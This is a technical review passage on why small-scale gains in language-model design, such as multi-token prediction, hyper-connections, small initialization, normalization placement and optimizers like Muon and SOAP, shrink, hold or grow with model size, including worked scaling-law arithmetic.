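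Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, found that multi-token prediction could still make models worse at 3 billion parameters. They trained on only 1.7 billion tokens, mostly ordinary text, and measured how well the main head predicted the next token. Four-token prediction raised the error from 1.08 to 1.18 bits per byte at 1.3 billion parameters and from 1.03 to 1.11 at 3 billion. Simpler heads that left the shared layers intact did just as badly, so losing shared layers does not explain the harm.

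A different schedule recovered roughly two-thirds of the lost accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters. Aynetdinov and Akbik started by training models to predict four tokens at once, then dropped one at a time until only the next token remained. However, the resulting models could no longer draft several tokens at useful speed.

Two other groups also got poor results from multi-token prediction in small models. In a small-scale test for *KORMo* (2025), a Korean language model, next-token prediction was the better general choice. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) reports that predicting three tokens as a unit helped larger models but hurt smaller ones.

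Whether a small test favours multi-token prediction depends on the task, and Gloeckle and colleagues saw the opposite pattern on artificial tasks. They trained models on children's stories and tested whether the models could complete an invented name that had appeared earlier. Two-token prediction greatly helped models with up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage was gone by 100 million. The researchers suggest that the extra target teaches a model to carry information between positions, and stops helping once the model has learned this. On polynomial arithmetic, multi-token prediction improved small models' accuracy more than making the models three times as large did.

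### Use in large models

According to *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 was the first model to use multi-token prediction at frontier scale. Its extra heads work in sequence instead of independently, and many later models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5, adopted this design.

MiniMax used multi-token prediction for M2, with a single extra token for most of pretraining. It gave the extra loss a weight of 0.3, later reduced to 0.1, whereas Gloeckle and colleagues had weighted every head equally. MiniMax also added the extra head to the 32-expert model (2 billion active parameters) from its test of finer experts. The MATH score rose by 1.7 points and the KorBench score by 0.9, while the other three scores changed by 0.4 points or less. MiniMax later expanded the module to draft three tokens. Faster generation could justify the method by itself, so its wide adoption is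 only weak evidence that it makes models more capable.

Teoh found a flaw in the standard version that gets worse with size. The error signal for an extra head depends on the difference between its predicted probabilities p and the actual token x. If q is the model's own next-token prediction for the same position, made later with more of the text available, the difference splits into two parts:

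p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part trains the head to match the main model. The second contains the randomness of the text, which does not shrink as the model improves. Removing the second part from the signal that reaches the heads and shared layers improved next-token prediction at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Like DeiT's recipe, this changes only the training, so some of the harm to small models may come from how researchers trained the extra heads.

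## Hyper-connections and small initialization: gains lost at scale, then recovered

Hyper-connections and small initialization both worked well in small models but had problems in larger ones. In each case, researchers found a specific cause and fixed it. Hyper-connections have since been used in some of the largest open models, while the fixed version of small initialization has been tried only in small ones.

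### From one stream to several

A residual connection adds a block's output to its input:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l)

Here x_l is a token's vector before block l, and F_l is an attention or feed-forward block. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

x_L = x_l + F_l(x_l) + … + F_(L−1)(x_(L−1))

Block L receives the vector x_l unchanged, plus everything the blocks in between added, however many there are. During training, error signals travel back along the same path, so even the first blocks learn. However, all blocks add to a single vector with a fixed weight of 1, so later additions can obscure information from an early block.

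Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single vector with several, called streams. With four streams, X_l has four rows, and the rule becomes

X_(l+1) = M_l X_l + w_l F_l(r_l X_l)

The read weights r_l combine the streams into one vector for the block. The write weights w_l set how much of the block's output each stream receives, and the 4 × 4 matrix M_l mixes the streams. In the stronger version, the model adjusts all these numbers for each token. The block still processes one vector, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs only about 0.15 percent more operations.

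The ByteDance team trained its models on 500 billion tokens. Four streams lowered the loss from 2.811 to 2.781 at 1 billion parameters and from 2.581 to 2.559 at 7 billion. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters learned 1.8 times as fast as its baseline. Hyper-connections showed no sign of a stability problem in these tests. The loss of the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model often spiked during training, while the loss of the model with hyper-connections never did.

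### Sixty matrices in a row

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a larger model, a mixture-of-experts with 27 billion parameters. But with hyper-connections, its loss suddenly rose around step 12,000 of 50,000, and its gradients became erratic at the same time.

They blamed the mixing matrices. With hyper-connections, an early vector no longer reaches later blocks unchanged, because every block in between multiplies it by another matrix. For example, suppose the matrix at every step mixes two streams and has rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8). Each row sums to 1.1, so if both streams start at 1, they hold 1.1 after one step, 1.21 after two, about 17 after 30, and about 304 after 60. If the rows summed to 0.9, less than 0.2 percent of the signal would remain after 60 steps.

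The DeepSeek model had 30 layers with two blocks each, for a total of 60 mixing steps. Xie and colleagues multiplied its mixing matrices together and found a peak amplification of about 3,000. If the amplification built up evenly, the gain was only 14 percent per step. With the same gain per step, their 3-billion-parameter model, which has 12 layers, would have an amplification of about 25. A small model could therefore have the same flaw without obvious symptoms.

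Depth can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model trained smoothly, and its reported parameter counts imply 32 layers, or 64 mixing steps. Something else, perhaps the data, the learning rate or the use of experts, must also affect how far the matrices drift from harmless values.

### Constraining the matrices

Xie and colleagues kept the mixing but required each matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns streams holding 1 and 3 into streams holding 1.6 and 2.4. The total is still 4, and both values stay within the original range. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold at any depth.

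To build such a matrix, the model makes every entry positive with an exponential, then alternately rescales the columns and rows until each one sums to 1. Twenty rounds give a close approximation. The largest amplification fell from about 3,000 to 1.6.

The constrained model, mHC, finished with a loss 0.021 below the ordinary model's and averaged 57.6 over eight tests, against 53.1 for the ordinary model. Unconstrained hyper-connections averaged 56.7 and beat the ordinary model on all eight, so they kept about four-fifths of the improvement despite becoming less reliable at this size. Still, a developer could hardly risk a much more expensive run on a design whose loss had jumped in a test run.

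Xie and colleagues also trained models with 3 and 9 billion parameters and found that the relative improvement in loss shrank only slightly with size. Training took 6.7 percent longer, mainly because the processors have to move four vectors in and out of memory instead of one. ByteDance's researchers had already acknowledged this overhead. In *Frac-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid it by dividing the existing vector into parts instead of adding more.

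### Use in larger models

DeepSeek adopted the constrained form for its next generation of models. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, its training took about 10^25 FLOPs, 1,500 times the compute of the 27-billion-parameter test. The model has 61 layers and 122 mixing steps. If unconstrained matrices amplified a signal by 14 percent at each step, they would amplify it about 12 million times overall.

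Training had loss spikes, but DeepSeek traced them to unusually large values in the mixture-of-experts layers. The constrained form therefore works at this scale, although we can't tell from the finished model how much worse it would have been with ordinary residual connections.

### Which part of the design helped?

Later experiments give a less flattering account of the constraint. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, switched parts of the design on and off in models with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active:

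| Read and write weights | Mixing matrices | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | – | 1.678 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 |
| Fixed | Constrained | 1.678 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 |
| Learned | Constrained (mHC) | 1.659 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 |

Mixing helps by itself only when it is unconstrained. With fixed weights, each block takes the average of the streams as its input and adds its output equally to all of them. Constrained mixing never changes that average, so every block gets the same input as it would with an ordinary residual connection.

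In DeepSeek's own early test, the mixing matrices accounted for 0.022 of the total improvement of 0.027, but those matrices were unconstrained. The constraint made mixing safe but removed nearly all of its benefit, and the learned read and write weights provided a similar gain instead.

Other developers have since dropped the mixing. In models with 30 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues lowered the loss from 1.579 to 1.561 with constrained mixing, and reached the same loss without any mixing. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares designs at 25 billion parameters. The loss was 1.617 with ordinary residual connections, 1.594 with mHC, and 1.590 with a version that has no mixing but sets a separate read weight for every entry of every stream. Alibaba used that version in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters in its main network. According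 to *GHC* (2026), Tencent has also adopted a design without mixing.

Removing the matrices may also make training more stable. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the normal learning rate to provoke the kind of instability that can occur in very large runs. With mHC, the size of the gradient spiked to about 1.9 million, while the versions without mixing stayed stable.

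The overhead of hyper-connections also depends on model size. Zhang and colleagues measured an overhead for mHC of 27 percent with vectors of 1,024 entries but only 7 percent with 6,144. It shrinks in wider models for the same reason that Canon layers' share of parameters does. A team that timed mHC only on a small model would therefore overestimate its overhead on a large one. Zhang and colleagues' own version has no mixing and reads the streams once every four blocks, which cut the overhead at the larger width to 2.4 percent.

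Teams at four companies have found that some form of hyper-connections lowers loss by about 0.02 in models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They used different data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a lucky run or a quirk of one codebase can no longer plausibly explain the improvement.

### Starting from smaller weights

Developers choose how large a model's random starting parameters should be. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, drew them from a normal distribution with standard deviation

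σ = d^(−γ)

where d is the number of inputs to the matrix. The usual choice is γ = 0.5. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs, that gives a standard deviation of 0.022, while γ = 1 gives 0.0005.

They suggest that small weights make a network learn simple patterns before complicated ones. The rows of its weight matrices line up in a few directions early in training and spread out later. Raising γ above 1 made the loss worse, because the blocks then add too little to the vectors passing through them.

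With γ = 1, the loss fell by about 0.05 at 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. A researcher who saw only these results could reasonably conclude that the benefit disappears in large models.

Hang and colleagues found two causes. One was a constant in RMSNorm. In practice, RMSNorm divides a vector h by

√(mean of h² + ε)

where ε prevents division by zero. A common value is 0.00001, which is negligible when the entries of h are of normal size. But with γ = 1 and vectors of 2,048 entries, the mean square at the start of training is only about 0.00000024, so ε dominates the sum. RMSNorm should bring the typical entry to 1, but by this formula it reaches only 0.15. In the smallest model, whose vectors have 768 entries, it reaches 0.38. Wider models start with smaller weights, so the same constant does more damage in them.

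The other cause was the attention sink. Transformers tend to put a large share of their attention on the first token, regardless of what that token is. Small initialization raised that share by about 11 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The team countered this with gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token.

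| Change at 1.5 billion parameters | Loss reduction, standard weights | Loss reduction, small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering ε to 10^(−12) | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Then adding gated attention | 0.004 | 0.047 |

Adding these effects to the original 0.003 gives small weights an advantage of about 0.08 after both repairs. Hang and colleagues estimate that this improves the model as much as making it 79 percent larger would. The average score on eight tests rose from 22.5 to 25.0, with the clearest improvements in mathematics, general knowledge and choosing sensible endings to short passages.

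The largest dense model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest mixture-of-experts model had 3.2 billion, about 0.5 billion of them active. The mixture-of-experts models showed the same loss of benefit and the same recovery. All the dense models trained on 36 billion tokens, so the larger ones had much less data per parameter. The paper lists only one learning rate for each size, so some of the advantage could come from a learning rate that happens to suit small initial weights better.

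Whether a laboratory would have noticed the problem depends on its existing code. DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test used an ε of 10^(−20), and Zhang and colleagues' models already had gated attention. A team that used both by default might have seen a large benefit at 1.5 billion parameters on the first try.

### A bad idea or a bad implementation?

A shrinking gain looks the same on a graph whether the idea has reached its limit or another part of the model is interfering with it. To tell which, researchers have to find a possible cause, measure it inside the larger model, remove it, and make the same change to the baseline. Lowering ε helped the model with small weights 38 times as much as the standard one. An equal benefit to both would have been an ordinary improvement and would not have explained why small initialization had stopped working.

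It also matters whether the repair leaves the original idea intact. The argument for small weights doesn't depend on the constant in RMSNorm, so changing the constant only repairs the implementation. The LSTM's small memory, by contrast, is central to its design, and the xLSTM had to replace it. Hyper-connections fall in between. Their repair kept the wider streams with learned reading and writing but removed free mixing, which had seemed to be the most valuable part.

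Restoring a lost gain is much stronger evidence than failing to restore it. Researchers who fail may have looked in the wrong place, and few will keep looking once a design has underperformed. But a team that tries enough changes at one model size will eventually find some that favour its own design at that size. The best check is to test the repair on a larger model that wasn't used to diagnose the problem. Several companies have done this successfully with hyper-connections. Small initialization has not yet been tested this way, since Hang and colleagues found both causes in the same 1.5-billion-parameter models in which they measured the recovery.

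## How tuning changes the verdict: normalization and optimizers

Small initialization seemed to stop working in larger models partly because of a single constant, and ordinary training settings can mislead researchers in the same way. Lourie and colleagues argue that small experiments have been unreliable mainly because they were poorly tuned. Small models are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones, and few researchers search long enough to find good values.

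### Hundreds of settings for each size

Lourie and colleagues trained Transformers with 4 to 268 million parameters, using random values for seven hyperparameters in each run. These included the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters; the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update; and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The team tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters. They fitted a scaling law to the best results and checked its predictions on the larger models.

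With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but predicted the larger models poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Other choices mattered less. For example, lowering the learning rate at the end of training made the predictions far more precise, but the law was recognizable without it.

Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28 percent chance of finding such a combination at the smaller size and a 73 percent chance at the larger one. Even 0.1 bits per character is a lenient threshold, because at four or five characters per token it is about 0.3 in loss per token, while hyper-connections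 improved the loss by only about 0.02.

The number of runs a search needs depends on how many hyperparameters matter near the optimum. If that number is γ and chance variation between runs is negligible, the gap between the best of M random runs and the optimum shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). Lourie and colleagues calculate that a search needing 100 runs when γ is 2 needs about 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3. They estimate that γ falls to 1 as models grow. By comparison, Google tried 25 configurations in its attempt to tune the Universal Transformer.

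Thorough tuning made the law accurate, but perhaps not enough to choose between similar designs. Its typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, or roughly 0.014 in loss per token. Many architectural gains are barely larger than that, and 268 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

### Normalization before or after each block

The 2017 Transformer used post-norm, which normalizes each vector after adding the block's output to it:

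x_(l+1) = Norm(x_l + F_l(x_l))

Pre-norm normalizes only the block's input:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(Norm(x_l))

Pre-norm passes the vector x_l to later blocks unchanged, as a plain residual connection does, whereas post-norm rescales it in every block and needs careful tuning to train.

The field took nearly three years to choose between pre-norm and post-norm. According to Lourie and colleagues, Baevski and Auli moved the normalization in 2018 to make training more stable. A year later, Nguyen and Salazar favoured pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. The question stayed open until 2020, when Xiong and colleagues showed theoretically that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training. Experiments on the question were expensive because pre-norm helps most in deep models.

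To see whether they could have found the answer with small models, Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 combinations of settings at each size for pre-norm. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. They also varied the number of layers from 2 to 48. The whole comparison took less compute than five training runs with a billion parameters.

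Post-norm was more sensitive than pre-norm at every size. Even at 134 million parameters, many post-norm runs ended near the same clearly inferior loss. Loss was a fair measure for comparing the two designs, because models with equal losses had similar accuracy on simple language tests regardless of design. Pre-norm, which the field eventually adopted, scaled better over the range tested.

Extrapolating to much larger models predicts that pre-norm will do better if the two designs share an irreducible loss, but that post-norm will eventually do better if each has its own. A researcher who relied only on the separate curves would have picked post-norm, which the field later abandoned. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at scales close to those tested.

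That was a sensible decision, but they already knew the answer, and we can't tell from one success how often the same reasoning would work. It would have failed for multi-token prediction, where the method that did worse in small models did better in large ones.

### How extrapolation magnifies errors

If researchers know the irreducible loss, they can subtract it and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line's prediction for a larger model is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the measured losses. With K model sizes, the weight on measurement j is

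h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

Here u_j is the logarithm of size j, ū is the average of those logarithms, and u* is the logarithm of the target size. The weights grow as the target moves away from the data. For four sizes, each double the one before, the formula gives these weights:

| Measured size | Weight in a prediction at 1 billion | Weight in a prediction at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
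| 4 million | −1.7 | −4.7 |
| 8 million | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 17 million | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 34 million | 2.2 | 5.2 |

If the reducible loss at 34 million parameters is 1 percent too high, the prediction is about 2.2 percent too high at a billion and about 5 percent too high at a trillion. A loss that is too high at 4 million has the opposite effect, because raising the left end of a falling line makes it steeper. A badly tuned smallest model can therefore make a design seem to improve faster with size than it does. This may have contributed to the prediction that post-norm would come out ahead, although the extra runs at small sizes should have reduced the problem.

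Researchers have to estimate the irreducible loss from the same measurements. When Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but levelled off at very different losses. Far beyond the data, comparing two designs therefore mostly means comparing their estimated irreducible losses. The team recommends making many runs at the smallest size but using most of the compute at the largest, because errors at the largest size affect the prediction most. They have not yet tested this plan.

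### A mistaken rule for model size and data

Small-scale choices also distorted the most influential early advice on scaling. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.88, where C is compute. They lowered the exponent to 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Two years later, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" put it at about 0.5, which means that model size and data should grow at the same rate. At the compute budget of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model trained for the 2022 study, Kaplan and colleagues' corrected formula gives a best size of about 820 billion parameters.

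Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They then corrected its suspected causes one after another, on two collections of web text:

| Training and analysis | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
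| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns a vector into word probabilities. Leaving it out of the compute count understates compute by about 10 percent in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest.

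The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan and colleagues used about 1.6 billion tokens for it at every model size. For small models, that was about as long as the best training run, or longer, so they had to train on more data than they needed. All models also used batches of about 524,000 tokens, which left the small ones with only a few hundred updates. These choices made small models seem to need extra data, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it actually does.

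The quality of the fit did not reveal the problem. In the reproduction, the estimated best model sizes lay almost exactly on a straight line. The curve of loss against compute was also nearly right, because the small models' losses were too high and their compute was underestimated, and the two errors almost cancelled. Developers who followed the resulting advice trained models that were too large on too little data. Gundlach and colleagues count the correction of this mistake as a 3.7-fold gain.

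Lourie and colleagues found that different ways of counting parameters had little effect on how well a scaling law predicts loss. The last layer can still matter for Porian and colleagues' question of how to divide compute between model size and data, because a law that predicts loss well can still give a poor division.

### Optimizers and their shrinking gains

Optimizers adjust the parameters during training, using gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each parameter. Most language models have used AdamW, which treats each parameter w separately:

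w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here m is a running average of the parameter's gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient. η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v keeps the updates of different parameters at a similar size.

The newer optimizer Muon works on whole matrices. It averages the gradients of a parameter matrix into a matrix M, which can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction in M. Muon updates the parameters with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength so that a few strong ones don't dominate. Computing the factors exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications. SOAP, a related optimizer, rotates the gradients to account for correlations between rows and columns, then applies an update like AdamW's.

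Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed that their optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by comparing AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they changed one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped noticeably, then used the results to predict good settings for the largest size. They measured speedup as the amount of data AdamW needed to match a rival's loss, divided by the amount the rival used.

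Many of the speedups claimed for new optimizers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Raising AdamW's learning rate in a widely used recipe made training up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model, as large a gain as many papers claimed for a new optimizer. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon and SOAP, fell from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, with 193 billion training tokens, AdamW's average score on ten language tests was slightly higher than Muon's (67.15 versus 66.98).

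A scaling law fitted to 16 of these runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though this is an extrapolation and could be wrong. Some other results were more favourable to Muon and SOAP, whose advantage grew when models of the same size trained on more data.

Wen and colleagues also showed that the ranking of optimizers could easily change. Doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased its advantage over another optimizer. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, so comparing them at the same weight decay would have been unfair. The ranking could also change near the end of a run, as the learning rate fell.

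### Transferring settings to larger models

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the gains had shrunk because the larger models used the wrong settings. Researchers can't afford hundreds of runs with a large model, so they tune a small one and use a rule to adjust its settings for the large one. The best-known rule is the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

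μP is designed to make each update change a layer's output by about the same amount regardless of the model's width. Each output is a sum over all the layer's inputs. AdamW's updates tend to line up with those inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. With twice as many inputs, the same learning rate changes the output about twice as much. Under μP, AdamW's learning rate should therefore scale as 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. A rate that works at a width of 512 should be divided by eight at 4,096.

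For Muon, the learning rate should instead be proportional to √(d_out/d_in), where d_out and d_in are the numbers of outputs and inputs. Muon's update gives all directions equal strength, so its effect on the output depends on the matrix's shape, not its size. For the matrices inside a Transformer, this ratio stays the same as the model gets wider, so the learning rate does too.

How the weight decay coefficient λ should change with width depends on the optimizer. Each step subtracts η·λ·w from the weights, where η is the learning rate, and Qiu and colleagues found that η·λ should fall in proportion to 1/width. With AdamW, a constant λ achieves this because η already falls with width. With Muon, η stays the same, so λ has to fall instead, and keeping it constant gives wide models too much weight decay.

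Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters, then used scaling rules to set its learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4 over AdamW throughout. The gains quickly disappeared when the team left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged as the models grew. When Muon used a scaling rule that suits AdamW, its gain was below 1.1 at the largest size. AdamW's settings were properly scaled in all these comparisons, so a poorly tuned baseline doesn't explain the result.

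This probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues adjusted Muon's learning rate for larger models but not its weight decay, because one value worked about equally well in their smaller tests. Qiu and colleagues point out that when the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a 40 percent change in compute. By the same arithmetic, a 1.1-fold compute gain and a 1.4-fold gain differ by only about 1.2 percent in loss.

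However, μP is not a complete solution. μP alone gave poor learning rates for SOAP in wider models, so Qiu and colleagues had to split large matrices into blocks of fixed size or control update size directly. The rule for weight decay came from experiments, not from μP, which calls for a constant η·λ. The researchers also warn that the best learning rate may need a further correction when width changes by more than a factor of ten.

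### Results from 2026

The first group has since reached a similar diagnosis in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which links the shrinking gains to constant weight decay. Their replacement, Hyperball, keeps the overall size of each parameter matrix and each update fixed. Muon was 20 to 30 percent faster with Hyperball than with ordinary weight decay in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Both groups found that a better treatment of weight decay preserves or restores the gain, but neither tested it beyond about a billion parameters.

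Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly 35 times the compute of the largest run in the 2025 benchmark. In a model with 30 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same batch size. It also had a higher average mathematics score (82.5 against 79.7) and the same coding score (62.2). In the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used twice AdamW's batch size and scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

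These results count against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, but we can't tell from them whether its gain is closer to 1.1 or 1.4. Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's, a method that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect. If Qiu and colleagues are right, better settings might have increased the gain.

Batch size may also matter. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW got worse with very large batches, while Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Large training runs use large batches to keep many processors busy. Qiu and colleagues used batches of only about 0.13 million tokens, and they expect that this understated the advantage of the newer optimizers.

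SOAP also calculated its rotation from outdated gradients, a fault that became serious only in larger models. In a 621-million-parameter model, it made the loss oscillate for a while before training recovered, but at 8 billion parameters it made training break down. Khona and colleagues fixed it by recalculating the rotation at every step with the current gradient included.

Muon may need similar adjustments. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) predicts that Muon's usual five-step approximation will become too inaccurate in some late layers of very large models. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists it with Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among the large models trained with Muon.

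Small-scale comparisons can still favour either Muon or AdamW, depending on whether researchers hold data or running time equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on language and image models when both optimizers used the same amount of data. With equal running time, AdamW was ahead on the language models, because the standard Muon code spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that cut the overhead of such optimizers to under 10 percent with better code.

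Muon also lost more than AdamW when the researchers tried only one setting, drawn at random from a fixed pool. Its expected shortfall on a summary of the validation results was 13.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for AdamW. A team that tries only one setting for each optimizer is therefore more likely to underrate Muon.

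## Why small-scale advantages shrink, hold or grow

Poor tuning explains much of the disagreement over optimizers, but it can't explain why hyper-connections made a 27-billion-parameter model unstable or why LSTMs fell behind Transformers. The documented cases have different causes, and researchers have tested only some of those causes.

| Change | Scales tested | What happened to the advantage | Best-supported cause | Basis |
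|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published Transformer changes (2021 retest) | 223M parameters only | Mostly absent in new code | Gains depended on the original code, tasks or settings | Inferred |
| Evolved Transformer (2022 comparison) | 19M to 2.2B | Level when tiny, then behind | Unknown | – |
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 1.6M to 29M | Grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold | The LSTM's small, fixed memory | Inferred |
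| Mixture-of-experts | 15M to 7B active | Predicted to vanish, but held or grew | The prediction came from tests with a fixed amount of data | Partly tested |
| MiniMax's linear-attention hybrids | Not published | Level when small, then behind | Early tests missed multi-step reasoning | Inferred |
| Canon layers | 1.3B to 8B | Unclear at 100 billion tokens, clear at a trillion | Noisy scores or too little training | Inferred |
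| Vision Transformers | 1.3M to 303M images | Behind ResNets, then ahead | Convolutions help most when images are few | Partly tested |
| Multi-token prediction | 0.3B to 13B | Harmful, then helpful | Unknown | – |
| Hyper-connections | 1B to 27B | Lower loss, but unstable at 27B | Mixing matrices amplified signals | Tested |
| Small initialization | 0.1B to 1.5B | Nearly vanished, then returned | A constant in RMSNorm, and attention sinks | Tested |
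| Pre-norm | 4M to 134M | Scaled better than post-norm | Better gradients early in training | Theory |
| Muon and SOAP | 0.1B to 1.4B | Shrank in one study, held in another | Weight decay not adjusted for model size | Tested |

A suspected cause is "tested" if researchers changed it and the advantage changed with it. It is "inferred" if it fits the results but nobody has isolated it, and "partly tested" if some experiments support it but it leaves part of the result unexplained.

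### Uneven tuning

A poorly tuned baseline exaggerates a new method's advantage. For example, rival optimizers looked better against AdamW than they were because AdamW's learning rate was set too low. Poor tuning can also make the advantage appear to shrink with scale, because small models are more sensitive to their settings.

Suppose two designs are equally good, but a team tries 256 settings for the new one and only 16 for the baseline. Lourie and colleagues use a rule that the best of M random runs misses the optimum by an amount proportional to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that matter. If γ is 2 in a small model, the new design's false advantage is proportional to 1/16 − 1/256, or 0.059. If γ is 1 in a large model, it is proportional to 1/256 − 1/65,536, or 0.004. With everything else equal, the false advantage shrinks by a factor of about 15.

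A real gain can also shrink if the new method's settings no longer suit larger models, as happened with Muon when its weight decay stayed constant.

### What larger models learn for themselves

Some changes give a network knowledge that it could otherwise learn from data. The assumptions built into convolutions help less when there are enough images to learn them from. This could explain why putting a ResNet in front of a Vision Transformer helped only at small compute budgets. A similar reason may explain why two-token prediction no longer helped larger models predict invented names.

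Built-in knowledge sometimes provides more than a head start. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites experiments on neural force fields, networks that predict the forces between atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and building this rule into the network changed the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute. Convolutions may behave differently because their assumptions are only roughly true of images, while the rotation rule is exactly true.

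### Failures that appear only at scale

The amplified signals in hyper-connections and SOAP's outdated gradients caused serious problems only in larger models. A scaling law fitted to small runs can't predict such failures, because the loss can follow the fitted curve until training breaks down.

A fix may also leave part of the problem unsolved in larger models. Xie and colleagues constrained how hyper-connections mix the streams, but each block could still add its output to a stream with a weight of up to 2. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a later language model, repeating this over many blocks can produce abnormally large values. The model's developers kept the limit at 2 at the start of training and gradually lowered it to 1.

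### Losses that the tests did not measure

MiniMax's hybrid models were weak at multi-step reasoning, but this did not show up on standard tests. The linear models also had trouble finding a birth year in a long passage, and their pretraining loss did not reflect it.

Weaknesses like these may exist at every size. In the 2022 comparison by Tay and colleagues, the base Funnel Transformer (223 million parameters) had a much lower pretraining loss than the small plain Transformer (60 million), at 1.83 against 2.02. Yet it scored lower on all three collections of language tests, including 62.9 against 65.3 on SuperGLUE. A team that measured only loss on its small models, and ran the language tests only on larger ones, could easily blame scale for a weakness that had been there from the start.

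### Gains per FLOP and gains per dollar

Compute-equivalent gains count operations, but developers pay for processor time. If two designs run on the same hardware, then

gain per dollar = gain per FLOP × (new design's FLOPs per second / old design's FLOPs per second)

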